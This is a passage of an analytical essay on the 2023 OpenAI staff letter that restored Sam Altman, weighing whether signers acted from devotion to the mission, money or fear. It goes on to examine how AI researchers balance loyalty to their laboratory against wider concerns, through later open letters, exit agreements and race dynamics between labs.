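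The information staff did get about Altman was reassuring. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote in an internal memo that the cause of Altman's firing was "a breakdown in communication" and not malfeasance or anything to do with the company's finances or safety.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters, wearing a guest pass. That night Murati told a director that she planned to bring the two men back, according to *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Shear had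 co-founded the video-streaming service Twitch and had long argued for more caution about AI.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research unit, with places for any OpenAI employees who wanted to join them. Before this offer, an employee who quit in protest would have given up his colleagues and probably his project, but now he could hope to keep both.

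### The letter

The staff letter began to circulate on Monday 20 November, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* contains the full text. The signers first wrote that OpenAI was the world's leading AI company, that it had never been in a stronger position, and that its work on safety and governance influenced global norms. They then told the directors that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman had put all this work at risk and "undermined our mission and company".

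In their letter, the staff complained mainly about the board's conduct and did not claim that Altman had been candid. They wrote that the directors had never provided written evidence despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. The complaint about evidence may well be accurate, since the directors could have kept the memo Sutskever wrote to themselves. But Sutskever also signed the letter.

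Ilya Sutskever signed the staff letter three days after voting to dismiss Altman. That Monday he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted taking part in the dismissal and had never intended to harm OpenAI. In 2026 he testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Mira Murati also signed.

The signers demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board first appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former Republican congressman. If the board refused, the signers might go to Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They wrote that they "may choose to resign", which a cautious employee could sign, but two sentences later they wrote that they "will take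 this step imminently", which the board had to worry about.

The signers' most serious accusation, made just before the threat, was that the board had told the company's executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

### How many people signed?

The number of signers grew throughout Monday, so reports from different hours disagree. *Wired* first reported 490, a figure repeated in Slashdot's *Nearly 500 OpenAI Employees Threaten To Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and the journalist Kara Swisher reported 505 out of 700. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported more than 500 in a story dated 10:45 a.m. New York time. By 2:33 p.m., Engadget had updated its story with Bloomberg's count of more than 700 out of about 770.

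The early reports overstated the share because they underestimated the number of staff. Swisher's 505 would be 72 per cent of 700 people but only 66 per cent of 770.

Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725 signatures. The highest count, 747 of 770 employees (97 per cent) by the end of Monday, comes from *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report in The Irish Times.

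The Financial Times attributed its figure to unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil*. It found that the signatures amounted to a majority of the staff but could not independently confirm that all of them came from employees. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the board had received the letter. The exact figure of 747 is therefore somewhat uncertain, but the signers would still be a large majority even if a hundred of the names were doubtful.

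### The board gives way

On Monday evening the board was still holding out. Sutskever had changed sides, but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were prepared to find out whether the employees would really quit. Some investors were looking into legal action against the board.

Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator to report within 30 days on how the board came to dismiss Altman. He also said publicly that the directors had not acted over any "specific disagreement on safety". But *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence for the dismissal, so he evidently had not seen any either. By Tuesday, the directors' own choice to run the company was making much the same complaint as the staff.

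404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* dates the settlement to that night, 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive under a three-member board chaired by Bret Taylor, whom the signers had suggested. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. D'Angelo stayed, although the signers had demanded that the whole board resign. Altman and Brockman returned to run the company but did not regain their board seats.

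The new arrangements took effect on 29 November. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor told the staff that Microsoft would send a non-voting observer to board meetings and that the board would oversee an independent review of what had happened. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so nobody had to carry out the threat. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the review by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it, and he rejoined the board.

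### Was the company's survival part of its mission?

The quarrel over Altman reflected a disagreement about what OpenAI was for, which came into the open in an exchange between the executives and the board. According to Sutskever's deposition, the executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as he remembered it, that it would be consistent, and he thought she had put it even more directly.

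This is one witness's memory, nearly two years later. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Toner has publicly called another part of his testimony false, the part about who arranged a call between the board and the rival laboratory Anthropic. But his version and the signers' agree about what she said. His also includes context that the letter left out, that she was answering an argument rather than announcing a plan. In December 2023 Toner told the *Wall Street Journal*, as Fortune (2023) reported, that the board's goal in dismissing Altman had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission".

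Her reply makes sense if the company is a means to its mission. The mission is about what happens to humanity, and OpenAI might one day get in the way of it, for example if it became reckless or if nobody could control its chief executive. Closing the company would then serve the mission better than keeping it open. OpenAI similarly wrote in its 2018 charter that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. If losing the company always counted as a betrayal of the mission, a chief executive could make himself impossible to dismiss by persuading his staff to leave with him.

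Even if the mission could survive the loss of OpenAI in some circumstances, that does not show it could have done so in November 2023. The board had said only that Altman was not candid with it, and its interim chief executive denied that safety was the issue. The board never explained in public why keeping Altman would be worse for humanity than losing the laboratory. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which letting OpenAI go would be consistent with its mission, but that at that time his answer was "definitely" no.

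The signers treated the company's survival as part of the mission, and they had a serious argument for doing so. The mission needed people and computers, and AI research would continue without OpenAI. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that if the researchers went to Microsoft, the impressive tools would come from Microsoft. She thought the dismissal might only move the commercialisation of AI out of OpenAI without slowing it. Microsoft's directors answer to its shareholders, so on this view the board would have given up its only influence over the technology without benefiting humanity.

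This argument is awkward because the signers were themselves threatening to cause the loss they warned about. If they could have pursued the mission equally well at Microsoft, the mission would have survived the end of OpenAI, which is close to what Toner had said. If they could not, leaving would have damaged the mission they accused the board of neglecting. Altman seems to have leaned towards the first view on Monday, when he wrote that they would all work together "some way or other" and added, "One team, one mission." A signer could reply that the threat was meant to make the move unnecessary, and that even a weakened mission at Microsoft was better than one under directors he thought incompetent.

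The signers' belief also resembles Lloyd George's view in 1911 that Britain's power was good for everyone. Someone who believes that OpenAI's success is good for humanity has no obvious reason to ask when humanity would be better off without that success. The signers didn't name any such circumstances, but they had little reason to in a letter written over a weekend to get their chief executive back.

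OpenAI's employees were only partly like Niebuhr's trusting patriots. They defied the board that governed them, demanded its evidence, and told it that it was incompetent. They had not lost their critical attitude, but they directed it at the board, which had the authority to put the mission ahead of the company. The letter they signed contains no criticism of Altman or the company.

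## Did OpenAI's employees sign out of loyalty, money or fear?

Niebuhr's paradox applies to the staff letter only if the people who signed it did so out of unselfish devotion. Employees who signed to protect their shares would fit the simpler idea that a group is selfish because its members are. Employees who signed because they were afraid to refuse would fit neither explanation.

More than 700 people signed, and hardly any have publicly explained why. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, and Ilya Sutskever gave their reasons under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Mira Murati testified about why she had wanted Sam Altman back, and a few others talked to reporters anonymously.

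The witnesses were not neutral. Musk, who owned a rival laboratory, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. His lawyers called Campbell, and it suited them if she had supported Altman reluctantly. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then signed a letter demanding his return, so he had an interest in defending both decisions. Musk lost because the jury found he had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so the verdict does not settle anyone's motives.

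It is also hard to infer much about the employees' motives from their signatures, because signing required so little sacrifice. The threat to resign was not binding, and Microsoft had offered all the signers jobs. The British volunteers of 1914 gave up their safety when they enlisted, whereas OpenAI's employees would have given something up only by carrying out their threat, which they never had to do. Even a mild preference for Altman's return, for whatever reason, could have been enough to make someone sign.

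### Devotion to the mission

Someone who signed for the sake of the mission would have considered where AI development was likely to be safest and cared how OpenAI behaved after Altman returned. Campbell's testimony is consistent with both.

She worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, on a team that tried to prepare the world for superhuman AI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports her testimony that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had attracted her. According to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of Business Insider's trial report, she signed because she feared that without Altman the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. She believed at the time that his return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate". Like the other signers, she threatened to bring about the result she feared, which makes sense if she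 expected the board to give in.

After Altman returned, Campbell worried that the new directors had less experience with safety than the ones they replaced, and she saw the company focus more on products. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had dissolved both of its long-term safety teams, and about half of her own team left instead of taking other jobs there. Campbell also left, because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She told the jury that it would be hard to achieve the mission without that work.

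Sutskever explained his change of sides mainly by the danger to the company. He called it a "Hail Mary", a long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, according to Observer. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports a similar account from Murati, who said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had pressed the directors to justify the dismissal more fully.

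Someone who signed to save the company was acting for the mission only if they thought the mission needed the company. Sutskever did think so in November 2023, according to his deposition. But he had also co-founded OpenAI and spent eight years building it, and few people are indifferent when their life's work collapses. He could have signed for humanity's sake, for OpenAI's, or for both without knowing how much each mattered to him. Campbell's reason is easier to classify because she compared OpenAI with another company and asked which would be safer for everyone else.

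### Attachment to Altman and to colleagues

If attachment to Altman explained the letter, the signers should have been willing to follow him anywhere. Greg Brockman and the three others who resigned on the Friday came close to proving their own willingness, because they left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. They may have expected to do well, but they didn't yet know where they would work.

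Most of the staff were less eager. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays Business Insider's interviews with current and former employees. They thought of Microsoft as slow and bureaucratic, and many were relieved that they did not have to go there. Insiders said that staff were ready to leave but intended to look for work at other AI start-ups, which would have separated many of them from Altman and from one another.

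The people who complained most about Altman also wanted him back. Sutskever accused him of lying. Murati testified that he set executives against one another and undermined her as technology chief, but she still wanted him to remain chief executive. So employees could sign without liking Altman or even trusting him much.

Altman may have appealed to personal loyalty. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified that the board heard reports of him and Brockman calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup." Her evidence is second-hand, and she lost her seat in the quarrel. If the reports were accurate, the two men were describing the directors as enemies when the staff knew least about the directors' reasons. Niebuhr would have expected people to be least critical in such a crisis.

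Attachment to colleagues probably mattered more. That weekend many employees posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media, which can be read as affection or as a reminder to the board of what it stood to lose. One employee told Business Insider that they had all left big corporations "to move fast and build exciting things". Such a person might fight hard to keep a job and a team he enjoyed, which is a kind of loyalty but involves giving up very little.

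### Money

OpenAI, like most start-ups, paid its employees partly in equity, a claim on the company's future profits. Employees usually can't sell their equity whenever they like, but in autumn 2023 OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy some of it at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Then the board dismissed Altman. If the staff had left for Microsoft, there would have been little of value for the investors to buy.

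An employee who cared mainly about money would have wanted OpenAI to survive at its full value, been more eager to threaten to leave than to leave, and not minded much whether Altman had been candid with the board. All of this appears in the anonymous interviews. One employee said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars" were at stake, along with the staff's equity. A former employee who was still in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". But DailyAI thought it too cynical to conclude that the letter was about money as much as anything else.

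*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, helps explain why a financial motive could defeat OpenAI's unusual structure. It treats the directors as guardians of a mission who share a company with investors. When the directors dismissed Altman, they nearly wiped out the company and its investors. Employees with equity shared the investors' financial interest.

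The other analysis, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, appeared in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025. Its title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who use "amoral drift" for the tendency of companies to abandon their social commitments under market pressure. In their example, a bidder offers to buy a clean company and make it more profitable by letting it pollute. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because his few shares hardly affect the outcome and he doesn't feel responsible for it.

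OpenAI's founders guarded against this danger by keeping power away from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they overlooked "superstakeholders", people such as employees and suppliers who held large stakes in future profits. Talented AI researchers are scarce, so they can press a company towards profit even without a vote on its board. OpenAI had moved its employees from the nonprofit to a for-profit subsidiary and given them equity there, though it had informed them of the nonprofit mission in their contracts.

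Like Hart and Zingales's shareholder, each signer was also one of many. More than 700 employees signed, so a signer could reasonably think that his own name made no difference, and he may have felt little responsibility for overruling the board, whether he signed for the mission or for the money.

It is harder to say how much money was involved. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, testified at the trial about what his stake was worth in 2026. KTVU reported more than $50 million, while The American Bazaar reported more than $10 million. Both could be true if the lawyers asked about several amounts. The company was worth much less when the staff signed the letter. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, put its value at the time of the trial at $852 billion, about ten times the 2023 figure. If Achiam had owned the same fraction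 of the company in November 2023, his stake would have been worth about $1 million by the lower report or $5 million by the higher one, which is still a great deal to lose.

Some evidence suggests money was not the main motive. Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity, though his lawyer would not let him say what he thought it was worth. On the Tuesday, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI's staff that Microsoft would match their pay. This would have reduced what they stood to lose financially by leaving, but most signers had already decided by then, and matching a salary is not the same as buying someone's shares at a valuation of $86 billion.

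Many employees therefore probably had a strong financial reason to want the letter to succeed, though they might have signed without one. An employee who believed OpenAI was good for humanity and also owned equity in it would have seen no conflict that weekend, because the mission and his equity both seemed to require the same thing. His equity may have affected him mainly by making him less willing to question that belief. Niebuhr's phrase "an alloy of projected self-interest" fits this employee better than it fits most patriots, who seldom have such a direct financial stake in their country.

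### Pressure to sign

Leopold Aschenbrenner did not sign. He worked on superalignment, OpenAI's effort to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. He later described his experience on a podcast. The blogger Zvi summarised his account in *OpenAI #8* and warned that it gave only one side.

Aschenbrenner said there was pressure to sign. He agreed that the board should resign but objected to details of the letter, in particular that the staff had not asked for an independent new board. They had in fact asked for two new "lead independent directors", so perhaps he wanted a firmer guarantee.

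Some time later he shared a memo with the board about OpenAI's weak protection against spies, and the company gave him an official warning for it. Before firing him in April 2024, it questioned him about the superalignment team's loyalty to the company and about what he had done during the board crisis. Its main official reason for firing him was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. He said that he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company told him it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not written the security memo. In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

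OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner just before he would have gained full ownership of equity worth nearly $1 million. He is a small counterexample to the theory that money settled everything, because in November he had refused to sign a letter that might have protected that equity. His dismissal is much weaker evidence about fear, since even by his own account his memo counted for more than the missing signature. The questions he was asked about his loyalty are more troubling, because an employee who expects such questions has a reason to sign whatever his colleagues sign.

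Zvi suggested that a huge portion of those who refused to sign were gone six months later, and that if the company was punishing them, the overwhelming support for the letter meant nothing. But by the highest count only 23 of the 770 employees had not signed, and some of those may have been ill, travelling or asleep. Non-signers who left could have done so because the company pushed them out, or because they disagreed with its direction and found other jobs. Signers left too, including Sutskever, Murati and Campbell, who had all gone by the end of 2024. To show retaliation, one would need to know how many of the 23 non-signers and the 747 signers left in the same months, and how many in each group OpenAI pushed out.

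Fear of the majority could well account for the last hundred signatures, but not easily for the first hundred, when there was not yet a majority to fear. On Monday morning nobody knew who would be running OpenAI by the end of the week. The directors still had the legal power to choose the chief executive, and the signers were calling them incompetent in writing, so a timid employee had reason to fear both sides. Refusing became more conspicuous as the list grew. When 500 people had signed, someone who had not was one of about 270. By the end of the day he was one of 23, if the count was right, and he could see that Altman was likely to win.

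### The expectation that everyone else would leave

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a crowd can act almost unanimously even when few of its members feel strongly. He imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the second person had needed two others, the first would have rioted alone.

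The letter may have spread in a similar way. Brockman and the three researchers were prepared to leave without waiting for anyone. Others might have signed once their managers had, or once most of their team seemed likely to leave. The number of signatures grew quickly on the Monday, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because reporters had already counted more than 500 by 10:45 a.m. in New York, which was 7:45 in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. So most of the signers had decided overnight or early that morning, and some of those who signed later may have been asleep rather than waiting for colleagues.

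An employee who thought the company would be better off without Altman could also have had a good reason to sign. Here is a hypothetical example. Suppose she cares only about safety, and gives each outcome a score:

| Outcome | Her score |
|---|---|
| The board wins and most of the staff stay | 12 |
| Altman returns and the staff stay | 10 |
| The board wins and most of the staff go to Microsoft | 4 |

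She would most like the board to win, as long as her colleagues stay. But if she thinks there is an even chance that they will leave, a victory for the board is worth only 8 to her on average, and she would be better off with Altman back. She should prefer the board to win only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that most people will stay. Each new name on the letter makes that harder to believe. An employee who cared only about his shares, or his friends, could reason in the same way with different scores.

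Fear fits the testimony best. Campbell, Sutskever and Murati all said they had feared OpenAI would fall apart, although one of them had voted for the dismissal and another had supplied much of the evidence for it. Fear also explains why people with little else in common, including safety researchers and employees hoping to sell their shares, signed the same letter within a day.

The signers were partly creating the danger they were responding to. The directors thought the staff might be bluffing, and the former employee who talked to Business Insider agreed. If many employees would have stayed, then each of them signed because the others seemed about to leave, and each signature made a mass departure seem more likely.

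Someone who expects her company to collapse has a reason to act only if the collapse would destroy something she cares about. For Campbell, that was mainly safety. For the employee who mentioned "millions and millions of dollars", it was evidently money. The fear of a collapse gave people with either motive a reason to sign, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how common each motive was.

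### How closely does Campbell fit Niebuhr's argument?

Campbell is the best candidate for Niebuhr's unselfish member, because she seems to have cared most about people outside the company. The beginning of his argument fits her well. OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity drew her there, and loyalty to an organisation that makes such a promise is broader than loyalty to a nation.

Niebuhr next says that devotion can become so fervent that it almost destroys a person's critical attitude. There is little sign of that here. Campbell signed because of how she compared two companies, and she didn't need to admire Altman to make that comparison. She also distinguished between what OpenAI wanted and what its mission required. When OpenAI's lawyers suggested to her that developing AI takes enormous computing power, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said that it was "not necessarily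 needed to achieve the mission". She said this in 2026, after she had left, so it is weaker evidence of what she thought in 2023. But her worries about the new directors show that she could still think critically about OpenAI after the crisis.

Her signature did give Altman power, as Niebuhr would have predicted, by helping to remove directors who had tried to control him. But she did not give him unqualified devotion. She supported him on the understanding that OpenAI was the safer place for the work, and when it dissolved her team she left. A soldier who loses faith in a war can stop fighting, but she could not take back her support for his return, because it had already helped change who controlled the company.

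The last of Niebuhr's claims, that humanity is too vague to inspire devotion, needs the most adjustment. Humanity evidently did inspire Campbell, but she could serve it only by working for some particular organisation, and in November 2023 that meant choosing between OpenAI and Microsoft. Her devotion to everyone therefore became support for one company, which is close to Niebuhr's conclusion, though she reached it without the fervour he thought necessary. She is most like the villager who counted the people downstream as equal to his neighbours and worked on the dam because he wrongly thought it did them little harm, though she may have been right about Microsoft.

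### Was she right to sign?

If Campbell judged the alternatives correctly, she chose the better of two imperfect companies and outsiders gained from her choice, so her case is not an example of the paradox.

Much supports this reading. A move to Microsoft would have put the same people, with the same ambitions, outside any nonprofit board's oversight. At OpenAI, Campbell's team survived for another year. She also continued to compare companies without obvious favouritism. As a witness for Musk, she said his company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

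OpenAI later shut down the teams she had hoped to protect. Her hopes for OpenAI were therefore too high, but this doesn't show that she was wrong to prefer it to Microsoft, which might never have set up such teams. Nobody can know what would have happened if the board had held firm that weekend.

A better objection is that she had more than two options, at least in principle. Employees with enough power to bring back a chief executive could have attached conditions to his return, such as completing an independent investigation first or guaranteeing the safety teams' budgets and staff. They demanded new directors, including two independent ones, but nothing specific about safety. Campbell couldn't have rewritten the letter alone, and on a chaotic Monday she may have had only a few minutes to decide whether to sign. Even so, the signers had more influence over OpenAI that day than they were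 likely to have again, and they used it mainly to get Altman back.

She may also have left a drawback out of her comparison. After November 2023, every director of OpenAI knew that dismissing Altman could mean losing the staff. Someone who cared about safety would have had to count that against his return, even if she trusted him, because a later board with a better reason to dismiss him might be afraid to do it.

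## When do AI researchers put a wider loyalty above their laboratory?

Rosie Campbell compared two companies during one chaotic weekend and backed the one she thought safer for everybody. Other AI researchers make a similar comparison when they decide where to work. Many of those who worry most about the dangers of AI have joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, because they think it is more careful than its rivals. Their concern for all of humanity leads them to work for the success of one company.

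### From humanity to one company

Their argument has four steps.

1. Somebody will soon build very powerful AI, whatever any one person does.
2. Some companies will take more care over it than others.
3. A careful company can do most good if its models are among the best, because it can then study the newest dangers, show competitors that precautions are practical, and get a hearing from governments.
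4. So people who care about humanity should help a careful company stay at the front.

A researcher can work for an AI company without much faith in it. She may believe that AI has a more than one in ten chance of destroying humanity, that nobody has an adequate plan, and that no private company should be able to take such a risk. She can still take the job if she thinks the world would be worse off without this company in the race. She may even think the company does harm overall but that her own work there does good, as a prison doctor can treat inmates without approving of the prison. And if governments did halt AI development, somebody would have to use the time to find out how to make AI safe, which probably requires people who know the most advanced models well.

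Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, seems to hold a similar view. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. He still works at Anthropic, which he thinks is trying its best but has no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people.

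The pressure to stay ahead can lead even a careful laboratory to skip a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its staff put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent if they build the first superhuman AI and 20 per cent if their rival does. They expect to get there first. A new safeguard would cut the danger from their own system to 8 per cent, but the delay would give the rival a 25 per cent chance of overtaking them. The total danger with the safeguard would be 11 per cent (three-quarters of 8 plus a quarter of 20), so by their own estimates humanity is better off if they skip it.

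The result depends on how dangerous they think the rival is. If they put the danger from the rival at 12 per cent, the total with the safeguard would be 9 per cent, and they would adopt it. Above 16 per cent, they would reject it. So the worse they think of their competitors, the more precautions they can drop with a clear conscience, and the competitors may be making the same calculation about them. If both laboratories adopted the safeguard, neither would lose ground and the danger would be 8 per cent.

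Shaya Zarkesh thinks something like this happened at Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and left about three months before he published his criticisms. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes the founders' purpose as sincere and the staff as altruistic. But he argues that the altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead made compromises on safety easier to justify. He argues that it also gave the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, above all OpenAI, because staff who judged other laboratories more charitably would find it harder to defend their own haste.

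In his account, Anthropic's leaders at first doubted whether they should do any research on making AI more capable. Later they meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually they saw progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Anthropic also removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. The removal follows from the argument, because a company that believes it must not fall behind can hardly promise to stop while others go on.

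### The case against trusting the careful company

Someone who joins a company because it is careful is relying on its leaders to stop when the danger becomes too great. Unless somebody else can make them stop, she has only their word that they will. Anthropic's critics think its leaders' record gives little reason to trust that word. They say that early investors were left believing the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which it then did, and that the trust and board meant to hold it to its purpose are too weak or too secretive to do so. On this view, employees should treat Anthropic as an ordinary competitor until its governance changes.

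The critics also accuse Anthropic of lobbying against strong regulation. The charge is damaging because Anthropic says competition keeps it from slowing down, and rules that bound every company would remove that difficulty. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin objects to a draft federal law that he says Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the draft, a government that wanted to halt the training of a dangerous model would have to prove to one particular court that the risk was imminent, and the order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also bar American states from halting a model over such a risk. Anthropic could answer that a government able to close an AI company at will would be dangerous too, but a company that wants a way to slow every developer down would still need to explain why it made that power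 so hard to use.

Anthropic has made sacrifices as well. Zarkesh credits it with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next big training run, and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. A company that cared only about winning probably wouldn't have done any of this.

His letter is most useful as evidence of how the argument affected his own judgement. He found it deeply unsettling to think that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse, and after he left he realised how far he had been reasoning towards the answer he wanted. This is quite close to Niebuhr's claim that devotion destroys a person's critical attitude, although the cause Zarkesh describes is being surrounded by intelligent, well-meaning people who shared his biases, rather than fervour. This is one person's memory, though, and he changed his mind further during hundreds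 of conversations with people at rival laboratories, AI safety campaigners and journalists, who have their own biases.

### What it could cost to speak

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when it came close to building AGI, and that he gave up equity to be free to criticise the company. The equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

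He had to make this choice because of OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose vested equity, which is pay they had already earned. So when a former employee stayed silent, outsiders could not tell whether she was content or protecting her equity.

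Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the provision, which he said he had not known about. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI said it would drop the clause from its standard paperwork, would not cancel vested equity, and would release former employees from their promises unless those promises were mutual. Anthropic had also put such clauses in some severance agreements, and in July 2024 one of its founders said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

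Unlike the signers of the staff letter, Kokotajlo accepted a large loss, before he knew that OpenAI would change its policy. He appears not to have signed that letter. Transformer names three other people who left by May 2024 and apparently had not signed it either: Leopold Aschenbrenner, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, and Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the superalignment team. If only 23 employees had not signed, at least one in six of them had left within six months. Of the four, OpenAI fired only Aschenbrenner. Kokotajlo and Leike both said they had lost confidence in the company's leaders or priorities, so disagreement explains their departures better than punishment does.

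### The right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI or still did. They wrote that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked the companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

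These demands conflicted with the companies' interest in controlling what the public hears about them. The signers stood to gain some protection, but for most of them this benefit was small compared with the risk to their careers. OpenAI replied that it agreed that rigorous debate was needed and already had an anonymous hotline.

The group was small, however, and nearly all who gave their names had already left the company they were criticising. The four signers still at OpenAI remained anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. The anonymous signers may have cared just as much about the public, but they evidently expected to suffer for saying so.

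### Backing a rival

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use the company's models without Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. When the government threatened to punish the company, hundreds of Google employees and a smaller number at OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They thought officials were trying to make each company fear that another would give in.

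Of the employees' letters, this one is the strongest evidence against Niebuhr. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was an opportunity for its competitors, and the signers asked their employers not to take it. They had no financial reason to help a rival, and unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they were not trying to rescue their own company. At the end of February, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said contained similar limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics, resigned over the agreement soon afterwards.

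Most of them still gave up little by signing, and OpenAI's leaders went ahead anyway. The signers' sympathy also had limits, since the restriction on weapons protects people anywhere but the one on surveillance protects only Americans. Niebuhr would have recognised this kind of loyalty, which extends beyond the company but not beyond the country.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Since each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" progress across the whole field.

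The number of signers depends on the date. One copy of the letter lists 1,171, and the blogger Zvi counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. By either count, far more people signed it than signed the 2024 letter, and nearly all of them could sign openly.

The researchers who signed the letter could do so because their employers agreed with them. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its other founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes supportive statements from both companies. An Anthropic engineer who signed was taking the same side as his chief executive, so we can't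 tell from his signature what he would do if the two disagreed. The letter was a slightly better test of loyalty at Meta, which declined to comment, although its AI division's chief scientist signed.

The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. Zvi, who admired the letter, noted that the signers were asking for the means to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. Some signed despite serious doubts. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

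The letter may still be sincere. The signers were asking for both laboratories to adopt the safeguard, and each company can want that for its own sake, just as both teams in Gary Bornstein's game do better if everyone keeps their tokens. Where such an agreement is possible, a researcher doesn't have to choose between humanity and her employer. She may have to choose later, when somebody proposes a particular rule that suits other companies better than hers.

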